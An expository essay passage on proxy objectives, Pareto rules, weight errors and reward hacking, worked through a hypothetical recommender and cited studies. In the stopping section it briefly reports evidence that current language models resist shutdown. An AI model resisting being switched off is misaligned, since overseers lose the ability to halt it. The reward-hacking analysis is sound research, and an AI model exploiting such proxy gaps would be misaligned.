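The amount of computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm needs a separate gradient for each objective. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) calls this impractical for large models and substitutes a method that needs less computation. Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the model's last layer, so their method guarantees a joint improvement only for changes to that layer.

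A system can also get stuck before it reaches the frontier. Every frontier state is Pareto-critical, but a Pareto-critical state may be only a local peak, separated by a dip from a state that dominates it. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods that require every objective to improve at every step stop at such peaks. The paper's method allows a loss on one objective when the weighted gain on the others is large enough. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, an AI judge gave this method 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for the method of Li and colleagues.

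A no-worsening rule can allow for this if it compares only the finished model with the old one. A temporary dip during training then doesn't break the rule, provided nobody uses the model in the meantime. When the change is to a live platform or an economy, people have to live through the dip.

### Stopping at the frontier

Once a system reaches the frontier, better search can't help. Suppose the recommender divides its slack equally between diversity and well-being, and the rule now uses the resulting state, (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), as its baseline. That state is worth 17.56 out of an attainable 20, but the rule permits no further move. It forbids cutting diversity by one unit, even though that would free enough room to raise revenue by 2.07 units.

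If the baseline is still the original start, the system may lower diversity and well-being back to 6 to make room for more revenue and quality. The best it can then reach is (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), worth 19.48. A baseline that rises with each improvement stops the system from giving up any gain, even when trading it for a gain elsewhere would be better overall.

The gradients at the frozen state, (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), also cancel under tradeoff weights in the ratio 2 : 2 : 6.78 : 6.78, if we count only changes that stay within the limit on room. This is the best feasible state for someone who values a unit of diversity 3.4 times as much as a unit of revenue. Nobody chose that ratio; it results from where the platform started and which attributes happened to receive the slack.

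The system would have room to improve again if the platform found a way to raise the limit from 100 to 110. It could then increase revenue from 2 to 3.74 without making anything else worse, and the state would be worth 19.31. A rough bound on the tradeoffs would also allow more changes.

### Improvements that harm nobody

Economists have debated a similar rule for more than a century. They call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so each person's well-being corresponds to an attribute.

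The legal scholar Calabresi, in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), argued that before the fact, changes that hurt nobody "must ex ante be a void set". If everyone knew of such a change and could make it, they would already have done so. Where they haven't, someone expects to lose, the change costs too much to negotiate, or nobody knows about it. Calabresi treats ignorance and negotiating costs as limits on what is feasible, so society is always on its Pareto frontier. He also counts every kind of loss, including envy, moral disapproval and the loss of a bargaining chip.

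Changes that make nothing worse are scarce in both public finance and law. *Or is economics* (2014), a post on the blog Mainly Macro, observes that a government limited to Pareto improvements, which leave no one worse off, could probably never reduce a high public debt, because the people who pay the extra taxes would lose. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, make the same point about court cases, which always have a winner and a loser.

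But Calabresi's general claim is true largely because of how he defines the frontier. If ignorance counts as a limit on what is feasible, an improvement that people have overlooked never counts as available. He accepts that discoveries can leave everyone better off in retrospect, but he describes them as moving the frontier outward. A system that searches better than people do would make such discoveries. The recommender begins with room to improve because nobody had optimised its original ranking, and Mistral-7B could improve on both objectives because nobody had trained it for both. Calabresi's argument applies better to a system that has been running for a long time, since it will have already made the improvements it can find.

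Others reply that the Pareto standard is too strict. The looser Kaldor-Hicks test accepts a change if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* notes that far more changes pass this test. Calabresi objects that unless the losers are actually compensated, calling such a change an improvement means weighing one person's gain against another's loss. With attributes in place of people, compensation is impossible even in principle, because extra ad revenue is no use to diversity.

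## What happens when an AI maximises a score with the right directions and the wrong weights?

A no-worsening rule uses directions as a filter. The system may pursue any goal as long as no attribute ends below its baseline. Designers can also use directions to build a score. They give each attribute a weight with the right sign, guess its size, and let the system maximise the total. Both uses need the same knowledge of directions, but wrong weights do much more damage in a score.

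Suppose the recommender's designers think ad revenue matters ten times as much as each of the other attributes, when all four matter equally. If the system uses these weights only to choose among changes that the rule permits, it uses all the slack to raise revenue and ends at (4.90, 2, 6, 6), worth 18.9. If it maximises the weighted sum instead, it ends at about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), worth 12.8. The platform was worth 16 at the start, so maximising the score makes it worse, even though every weight has the right sign.

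### Scores that leave attributes out

The most extreme underestimate of a weight is zero, which leaves the attribute out of the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system maximising a proxy settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. Suppose diversity were omitted and still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would make room for more revenue and so raise the proxy, which means the system had not yet reached the maximum. This explains why maximising only revenue and quality in the earlier example lowered the recommender's true value from 16 to 14.14.

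The proof requires only that the proxy rises with each attribute it includes. Neth points out that the proof therefore also applies when one of those attributes is something nobody values in itself, but which designers chose because it usually accompanies something people do value.

Driving some attributes to their minimum can still raise overall value if the gains elsewhere are larger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the losses outweigh the gains. For every level of value $u$, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least $u$, ignoring the attributes' lower limits, must be compact, which means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. If this condition holds, then for any $u$, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value to $u$ or below, as long as some unmentioned attribute can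 fall far enough. If it fails, a system can maximise some incomplete proxy while true value keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

The first half of the proof resembles the argument about diversity. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least $u$ has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can lower an unmentioned attribute to make room for more of a named one, which raises the score further. The new state must be worth less than $u$, because it scores higher than every feasible state worth at least $u$. So a system that keeps raising its score must end up in states worth less than $u$.

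One of Neth's examples illustrates the unlimited losses in this theorem. It has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with a true value of $x+y$ and the constraint $2^x+2^y\le 20$. If the proxy is happiness alone and beauty can't fall below 0, the system ends at (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the system ends at (4.32, −10), worth −5.68, having lost ten more units of beauty for 0.07 more units of happiness. The recommender can't illustrate such losses because its constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up room instead of freeing it.

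### When does leaving something out make things worse?

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the attributes can fall. In the example with a lower limit of 0, compactness holds whether the world starts at (3, 3), with a value of 6, or at (2, 2), with a value of 4, but optimisation makes the first world worse and the second slightly better.

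The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every value function with a lowest possible value. Suppose we replace the total $x+y$ with an S-shaped function of it that always stays between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, and maximising happiness still leads to the same poor corner. But every state that satisfies the constraint is now worth at least 0, and those states stretch to infinity, so compactness fails. Since changing only the scale can break the condition, it can't be what makes the proxy harmful.

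He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in any best feasible state, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. A system that maximises the proxy then can't reach a best state, because it drives all the unmentioned attributes to their minimum. Actual Balance requires that at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum now, and that its fall to the minimum would leave the world worse than it is today, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy then makes the world worse than it was at the start.

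These conditions need much less information about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank against the start. Whether an incomplete proxy makes people worse off therefore depends on how states rank, not on how much better one state is than another.

Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be, though. The recommender fails it because, with diversity at zero, the platform could still reach (5.77, 5.77, 0, 5.77), which is worth 17.3, more than the start. The same is true of well-being. Yet maximising revenue and quality does leave the platform worse off, because the system drives both diversity and well-being to zero, and no state like that is worth more than 14.14. The condition only needs to require that the start be better than every feasible state in which all the unmentioned attributes are at their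 minimum.

Neth also measures the loss from the recommender's proxy in two ways. It is 5.86 compared with the best state and 1.86 compared with doing nothing. Learning and maximising true value instead of the proxy is therefore worth at most 5.86. But if a filter lets the system raise revenue and quality only as far as the slack allows, the system ends at a true value of 19.48, and learning the full value function is then worth at most 0.52.

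### Scores that name every attribute

Designers might list everything that matters and get every direction right, but still get the weights wrong. Neth mentions this kind of proxy but sets it aside. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies it and calls it a "tradeoff proxy", because it can differ from people's values only in how it makes tradeoffs.

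In the recommender, a system that maximises a sum with weights $w_1,\dots,w_4$ ends with attributes in proportion to those weights, and true value is

$$10\cdot\frac{w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2+w_4^2}}.$$

| Weights (revenue, quality, diversity, well-being) | End state | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| (10, 1, 1, 1) | (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99) | 12.8 |
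| (100, 1, 1, 1) | (10.00, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | 10.3 |

The complete score with weights (10, 1, 1, 1) does worse than the one that ignores diversity and well-being. Smaller errors do much less harm here, and doubling the weight on revenue still leaves 18.9. But if the designers give revenue more than about four times its correct weight, the platform ends up worse than it started.

How bad can such a score be? Cross and colleagues prove that the answer depends only on the frontier. Assume that the feasible states are bounded, and pick any level of value below the best attainable. A score that rises with every attribute can force true value down to that level if and only if some frontier state is that bad. "Force" here means that the expected true value ends at or below the level however the system optimises, as its power grows without limit. (Their frontier also includes states that the system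 can approach but not quite reach.)

A system that maximises the score ends on the frontier, because any feasible state that dominated the top-scoring one would have a higher score, which is impossible. So the system can't do worse than the worst state on the frontier.

The other half requires building a harmful score for any bad frontier state:

1. Consider all the states, feasible or not, that are at least as good as the bad state on every attribute. The bad state is on the frontier, so it is the only feasible one among them.
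2. Wrap a surface closely around this region so that it touches the feasible set only at the bad state, and so that no point on the surface dominates another.
3. Slide copies of the surface up and down the diagonal, raising or lowering all attributes equally, until they fill the whole space. Give each state a score equal to how far the surface has to slide to reach it.

Because no point on the surface dominates another, a state that dominates a second state lies on a higher copy of the surface. The score therefore rises with every attribute. No copy above the original contains a feasible state, so the bad state has the highest score of any feasible state.

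A simpler formula does the same in the recommender. It scores each state as its ad revenue plus a thousandth of the cube of each other attribute. This score rises with all four attributes, but the feasible state with the highest score is (10, 0, 0, 0), which is worth 10, and no frontier state is worth less. Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights can lead arbitrarily close to this state but never to it, because the first small amount of diversity takes almost no room.

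Cross and colleagues also give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant, buying ingredients within a budget and preparing the meals. Its objective covers the number of meals served and how satisfied the customers are, and it has accurate data on both. Because the budget is limited, buying better ingredients means serving fewer meals. Every efficient use of the budget is therefore a frontier state, including the one that serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. A score can reward both attributes and still be highest in that state.

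Completing the list of attributes doesn't improve the worst case in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A system that maximises an incomplete proxy also ends on the frontier, because it would use any remaining room to improve an attribute included in the proxy. By Cross and colleagues' theorem, some complete score with every direction right leads to the same state.

### What right directions still rule out

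Maximising a score with the right directions never leads to a state that another feasible state dominates. In the recommender, it can't lead to (0, 0, 0, 0), the worst state, and true value can't end below 10. Cross and colleagues show that a score with the right directions can lead to the worst feasible state only if that state neither dominates nor is dominated by any other. They consider feasible sets with such a state possible but unnatural.

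This protection is valuable because a score without it can be nearly perfect and still lead to disaster. In another example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. A score could match these values in the first three cases and give the crash a 1. Cross and colleagues prove that in any continuous, bounded world, a score can agree closely with human values on all but a tiny share of states and still be highest at the worst one.

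Knowing the directions would prevent the crash. If the attributes are "the first train goes straight" and "the second train goes straight", any score that rises with both is highest when both trains go straight, whatever the weights. That state is the only one on the frontier, so there is no tradeoff to get wrong. Wrong weights are more dangerous when the frontier states differ more in value.

None of this shows that harmful scores are likely. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that such scores exist, and that estimating how likely they are would require assumptions about which scores training tends to produce. They suggest that training may favour simple functions, but a function's probability then depends heavily on how one measures simplicity. The surface in their proof is contrived, but the weights (10, 1, 1, 1) are simple, and a designer could easily choose them by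 mistake.

### Can a wrong score never conflict with true value?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy score unhackable if no change of policy raises its expected total while lowering that of the true reward. They prove that when a system may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

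The core of the argument uses a coin toss. If true value and the proxy never conflict, they can share a best policy and a worst one, so we can rescale both to give the worst policy 0 and the best policy 1. Suppose a third policy has a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0.6. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the best and worst policies gives 0.5 on average on both scales. Switching from the coin toss to the third policy therefore raises the proxy score to 0.6 but lowers true value to 0.4. The proxy can avoid every such conflict only if it gives each policy the same number as true value does, and then it contains all the tradeoffs.

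This version of the argument applies only to a system that can toss the coin once and stick to the result. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to systems that choose each action using only the current state. The theorem also holds among only the policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or among only those that are nearly free of randomness.

So any score with wrong weights can conflict with true value on some policies. The theorem doesn't apply to the no-worsening rule because the rule isn't a score. A score has to rank every pair of policies, including pairs the directions can't rank, while the rule leaves those pairs unranked and keeps the current policy.

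With a small set of options, some wrong scores are safe too. Skalse and colleagues' example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight options:

| True worth (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Weights in the score | Conflict among the eight options |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic alone scores higher than bedroom and kitchen, but is worth 1 against 2 |
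| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom score higher than kitchen alone, but are worth 2.5 against 3 |

For this robot, equal weights are safe exactly when no room is worth more than the other two together. Having the right directions doesn't guarantee this, but checking it takes much less information than knowing how much each room is worth.

The safety is lost when outcomes are uncertain. If cleaning the attic is worth 1 and cleaning the kitchen is worth 2, then a 90% chance of cleaning the kitchen, and otherwise doing nothing, is worth 1.8. But an AI that weights the rooms equally scores that chance at 0.9 and cleaning the attic for certain at 1, so it chooses the attic.

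Skalse and colleagues prove that for every finite set of policies, if at least two of them behave differently, some unhackable score is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. To find one, they gradually change the true reward toward a score that reverses the order of some pair of policies. The two policies in a pair must tie before their order reverses, and a score with ties but no reversals is unhackable. This doesn't help a designer much, because the procedure starts from the true reward.

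Unhackability is a very demanding standard. Two scores fail it if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, including a pair the system would never encounter. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that its score omits the benefit of doing so. They also stress that a hackable score won't necessarily lead to hacking.

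### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the standard as too restrictive and replace it with a statistical one. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, such as normal driving. The paper calls this pattern the base policy. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns.

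In one traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of vehicles and the true goal is short commutes. In normal traffic, higher average speed means shorter commutes, but this stops being true when self-driving cars learn to maximise average speed.

A score with the right directions can still be negatively correlated with true value. Cross and colleagues mention a case with a true value of $2a+b$ and a score of $a+2b$. If the base policy keeps the system on a frontier where $a+b=10$, true value is $10+a$ and the score is $20-a$. Every gain in the score is then an equal loss in true value, and their correlation is −1, although both functions rise with both attributes. If the attributes vary independently, the correlation is positive, but maximising the score can still reduce true value. With equal variances, a score with weights (10, 1, 1, 1) has a correlation of 0.64 with the recommender's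 true value, yet maximising it leaves true value lower than it was at the start.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the proxy reward for departing from the base policy. They prove that the true reward improves by at least the proxy's gain minus a suitable penalty, and that the penalty must be larger when the correlation between proxy and true reward is weaker. The penalty works best when it compares the situations the two policies lead to, as well as the actions they take. The method prevented reward hacking and improved on the base policy in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training a language model from human feedback. To set the penalty from the theory, though, a designer must know the correlation, which can't be worked out from the directions alone.

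### Stopping before the losses begin

Staying near the base policy is one way to limit optimisation. Another is to let the system pursue its score and stop it in time. Suppose the recommender has the weights (10, 1, 1, 1) and always makes the feasible change that raises its score fastest:

| Point on the path | State | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 |
| Slack runs out | (4.20, 2.22, 6.22, 6.22) | 18.87 |
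| True value peaks | (5.46, 2.15, 5.73, 5.73) | 19.06 |
| True value is back where it started | (9.12, 1.47, 2.71, 2.71) | 16 |
| Score is highest | (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99) | 12.81 |

Even with badly wrong weights, the first part of the path is a large improvement. Neth's chill optimisation, in which an overseer stops the system when things start getting worse overall, would reach 19.06. A no-worsening rule that stopped the same path when diversity was about to fall below 6 would reach 19.01, only 0.05 less, and would require a much less demanding judgment.

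The overseer also has to make that judgment around the peak, where it is hardest because true value barely changes from one step to the next. Stopping somewhat late does little harm, because until the fourth row of the table the platform is still better than it was at the start. But Neth notes that the plan depends on the system letting people switch it off. He cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of that is role-play.

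Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised harder. They built small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and drew pairs of random reward functions. One function in each pair was the true reward, and mixtures of the two were proxies of varying quality. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems.

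Their geometric explanation describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The true reward and the proxy are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so each increases fastest in a fixed direction through the space of policies. If the angle between these two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises true reward. Eventually the system reaches the edge of what is feasible and must turn to follow it. Each turn takes the system further from the proxy's direction and may also point it away from the true reward's direction.

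This suggests a stopping rule for when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. The system should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times what it would gain if it could move straight along the proxy's direction. At that point, the path has turned so far that some possible true reward within the angle $\theta$ would start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on a path whose gains keep shrinking, stopping there gives the best guarantee over all the true rewards within that angle.

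In the recommender example, the angle between (10, 1, 1, 1) and the true weights is about 50 degrees. A designer who knew this would use the rule to stop the system at 19.05, almost at the peak. A designer who knows only the directions knows that the angle is less than 90 degrees, because the angle between any two sets of positive weights is. With $\theta$ at 90 degrees, the rule stops the system as soon as it has to turn, which is when the slack runs out, at 18.87. So knowing the directions is enough to justify taking the free gains, but going further safely requires some limit on how wrong the weights are.

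In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, early stopping prevented the drop in every case. Stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment, with smaller losses when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the designer sets $\theta$ too low, the guarantee fails, and the result is at worst as bad as with no stopping rule.

A very crude score can therefore be useful if the system doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit above zero on how much information a designer can supply about true reward, there is some proxy within that limit that, when optimised gently enough, gives better results than the best policy chosen without information. The theorem requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. It shows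 that a safe amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it.

These results also depend on the path the system takes. If a wasteful system made things worse from the first step, a rule to stop it when the decline became visible could only limit the damage.

### Changing the score along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose to replace the score repeatedly as the state changes. Their scheme relies on what they call an attribute's sensitivity, which is the value of a little more of it divided by the room it takes:

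$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

where $U$ is true value and $C$ is the amount of room used. In the recommender this is $1/(2s_i)$, so at the start it is 0.25 for revenue and quality and 0.083 for diversity and well-being. Moving a small amount of room from diversity to revenue gains three times as much as it loses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value, at least near the current state, if the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and the true tradeoffs among them. The system must also be efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for an included one. This holds because the benefit of shifting resources to more sensitive attributes grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the error from treating sensitivities as constant grows with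 its square, so the benefit exceeds the error if the change is small enough.

People then check in regularly, work out which attributes are now most sensitive, and supply a new proxy. The system has to move slowly enough to stay in the safe neighbourhood between checks. If a proxy can name only two attributes, the guarantee lasts until the three most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. In the recommender, this might happen at (4.62, 4.62, 4.62, 6), which is worth 19.86.

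To reach the best state, the scheme needs one more restriction. In each round the proxy names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else constant. Breaking ties in the order of the list, the recommender gets there in four rounds:

| Round | Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | revenue and diversity | (5.48, 2, 5.48, 6) | 18.95 |
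| 2 | quality and well-being | (5.48, 4.47, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.90 |
| 3 | revenue and quality | (5, 5, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.95 |
| 4 | diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

The first round already lowers diversity from 6 to 5.48, which a no-worsening rule would forbid. The scheme can do this safely because people know that the room is worth more when the system uses it for revenue.

Neth objects that designers lack this knowledge. Any attribute might have to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. To calculate sensitivities, they must also know how true value responds to each one. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. The last version also requires the system to hold unmeasured attributes constant, and the proof relies on compactness, which excludes value functions with a lowest possible value.

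The objection may overstate how much people must know at once, since each round needs only the two extreme attributes and the tradeoff between them. But people still have to judge that tradeoff, and repeating the judgment doesn't correct a consistent mistake. Suppose the people who update the recommender's proxy believe throughout that revenue matters ten times as much as any other attribute. They will keep moving room toward revenue until the sensitivities look equal to them. This happens at (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), the same state the fixed score with those weights would have produced.

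## How much do rough tradeoffs add, and when do exact weights not matter?

Giving ad revenue ten times its correct weight ruined the recommender, while doubling the weight did little harm. If rough weights are usually good enough, a designer can skip most of the work of finding exact ones. Psychologists found decades ago that the sizes of the weights hardly matter for predicting things like students' grades, as long as the signs are right.

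### Predicting with the right signs

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of combining measurements into one prediction. One of his datasets covers 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The task was to predict how the faculty would rate them from their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. The usual method is regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also tried equal weights, as well as weights with the right signs but random sizes, drawing 10,000 random sets for each dataset. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect:

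| What they predicted | Human judges | Random weights, right signs | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
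| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Random weights with the right signs did at least as well as the average judge in every row, and equal weights did better than random ones. Equal weights also beat regression for both groups of students (the two Illinois rows concern the same students). Regression clearly beat equal weights for the psychiatric patients, where it had 861 cases to set 11 weights. Dawes says regression needs 15 to 20 cases per weight to beat equal weights. In the ellipse experiment, equal weights reached 0.97 even though the true formula multiplied features together and so wasn't a weighted sum.

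Exact weights can matter little because weighted sums with the right signs tend to be correlated with one another. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ have a correlation of 0.80, even though they give the larger weight to different variables. For Dawes, the "whole trick" is to choose the right variables and then add them up. Experts are good at identifying which variables matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

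One of Dawes's examples is a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the candidates on each point. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The winning bullet was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one, and less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. It therefore dominated the standard bullet, and a no-worsening rule would have permitted the change without any weights. The city needed weights only to choose among the undominated bullets. Dawes counts eight of these.

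Equal weights still require more than directions. Dawes first rescaled each measurement by how much it varied in the data, because adding raw test scores to raw grades would be meaningless. That common scale is based on ordinary cases, and a system that optimises hard can move far outside them.

### Choosing among undominated options

The agreement between weighted sums also depends on how the attributes are correlated. If $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ is

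$$\frac{4+5\rho}{5+4\rho}.$$

This is 0.93 when $\rho$ is 0.5, but zero when $\rho$ is −0.8. Negative correlations are uncommon among graduate school applicants because strong students tend to be strong in several ways. But Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, point out that a decision maker should first discard the dominated options. Any remaining option that is better than another on one attribute must be worse on some other attribute, so the attributes tend to become negatively correlated.

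They report a simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 random options and five attributes, in which 100 options were undominated. The true weights were (81, 49, 25, 9, 1), and the table shows how well other weights reproduced the true values:

| Weights used | Correlation, all 1,000 options | Correlation, 100 undominated options |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 7, 5, 3, 1) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.51 |
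| (1, 3, 5, 7, 9) | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| (1, 9, 25, 49, 81) | 0.16 | −0.27 |

Once the dominated options were removed, equal weights lost much of their accuracy and weights in the reverse order became misleading, although both sets had the right signs. Weights with the right signs and the right order remained almost perfect, even though they weighted the top attribute nine times as heavily as the bottom one, instead of 81 times.

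Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee the right choice. In another example from Stillwell and Edwards, a buyer has four undominated cars to choose from, and her true weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1):

| Car | Scores on the four attributes | Value to the buyer | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37, 77, 99, 96 | 65.1 | 77.25 |
| 3 | 89, 85, 28, 63 | 78.7 | 66.25 |
| 7 | 2, 81, 29, 0 | 36.1 | 28 |
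| 8 | 5, 91, 0, 0 | 38.4 | 24 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.90, but a buyer who uses equal weights would choose car 2 and get 17% less value than she could have had.

### What a ranking of the attributes adds

If the order of the weights matters so much, a designer could ask people only to rank the attributes by importance. For 20 attributes, a ranking takes about 61 bits, compared with 20 for the directions and 126 for weights at 1% precision. Ranking still requires people to make tradeoffs, because they must judge whether a unit of diversity is worth more than a unit of revenue. The ranking also depends on how each attribute's unit is defined.

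Several formulas turn a ranking into weights. With four attributes, the rank sum formula uses the proportions 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, and the rank reciprocal formula uses 1 : 1/2 : 1/3 : 1/4. The rank order centroid averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, which gives 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, Barron and Barrett (1996) tested how well three formulas find the best option. They described all three as "surprisingly efficacious" and the centroid as the most accurate.

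Stillwell and Edwards also reanalysed three real studies in which people had stated exact weights. For seven school desegregation plans in Los Angeles, with 144 attributes, values based on ranked weights had correlations of at least 0.98 with values based on the stated weights. Equal weights gave correlations of at most 0.92, but every method picked the same plan. For 31 undominated cars, the correlations were 0.73 with equal weights and 0.80 to 0.93 with the ranking formulas. In the third study, which compared six possible nuclear waste sites, equal weights put two of the 15 pairs of sites in the wrong order, the rank sum formula one, and the rank reciprocal formula five. So a correct ranking of the attributes can still give poor results if the formula spaces the weights badly.

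*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared weights from eight formulas with a large sample of weights from real decisions. The sum reciprocal formula, which combines rank sum and rank reciprocal, came closest. Making each weight 71.6% of the one above it did just as well on three of the four measures. With ten attributes, that rule makes the top weight about 20 times the bottom one, which suggests that equal weights poorly describe what people want when there are many attributes.

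People's stated ratios also contain errors, which might cancel the advantage of asking for them. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated judgments with random errors and found that ratios still led to better decisions than rankings in some conditions.

### The shape of the feasible set

These studies compare existing options. An optimiser can create new ones, so the damage from wrong weights depends on what it can create.

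Suppose the true weights on four attributes are (4, 3, 2, 1), and a limit on the sum of the squared attributes makes the feasible set round, as in the recommender. If $w$ are the true weights and $v$ the ones in the score, the system again ends with attributes in proportion to $v$, and the share of the maximum value it achieves is

$$\frac{w\cdot v}{|w|\,|v|},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. For equal weights this is $10/(2\sqrt{30})$, or 91%. The same number is the correlation between the two scores across cases whose attributes are uncorrelated and vary equally, so on a round set, weights that predict well also optimise well. Small errors cost very little because the cosine is flat near zero, and an error of ten degrees loses only 1.5%.

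If the limit is instead on the plain sum of the attributes, so that every unit uses the same amount of the budget, the system puts the whole budget into whichever attribute has the largest weight in its score. If the designer gives the fourth attribute a weight even 1% larger than the others, the result is 25% of the maximum, because a unit of the fourth attribute is worth 1 and a unit of the first is worth 4. A plain weighted sum with the right directions is therefore enough to lead to the worst frontier state, whereas the proof that some such score can lead to any bad frontier state used an elaborate surface.

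Most real limits probably lie somewhere between these two. The middle column below uses a nearly flat set, in which the limit is on the sum of the attributes raised to the power 1.1:

| Weights in the score | Round set | Nearly flat set | Flat set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 91% | 71% | 25% to 100%, depending on how it breaks the tie |
| Fourth attribute favoured by 1% | 91% | 70% | 25% |
| Fourth attribute favoured by 30% | 87% | 36% | 25% |
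| Rank reciprocal (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4) | 98% | almost 100% | 100% |

As the set gets flatter, the order of the weights matters more and their spacing matters less. On a flat set, the designer only needs to know which attribute gives the most value per unit of room. If the fourth attribute took a fifth as much room as the others, it would be the best use of the budget despite having the lowest weight, because it would give 5 per unit of room and the first attribute would give 4. Engineers can measure how much room each attribute takes, but they would need to know the weights to within a factor of about 1.25 to tell whether the fourth attribute beats the first.

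### Bounds on tradeoffs

A designer may also know a tradeoff weight roughly but not exactly. For example, people may agree that a unit of diversity is worth between half a unit and two units of revenue.

Each possible change can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a plane, with the change in revenue running to the right and the change in diversity running upward. Someone who knows only that more of each is better can approve the arrows in the upper right quarter, where both improve, and reject those in the lower left quarter, where both get worse. If changes are equally likely to point any way, that knowledge is enough to judge 50% of them.

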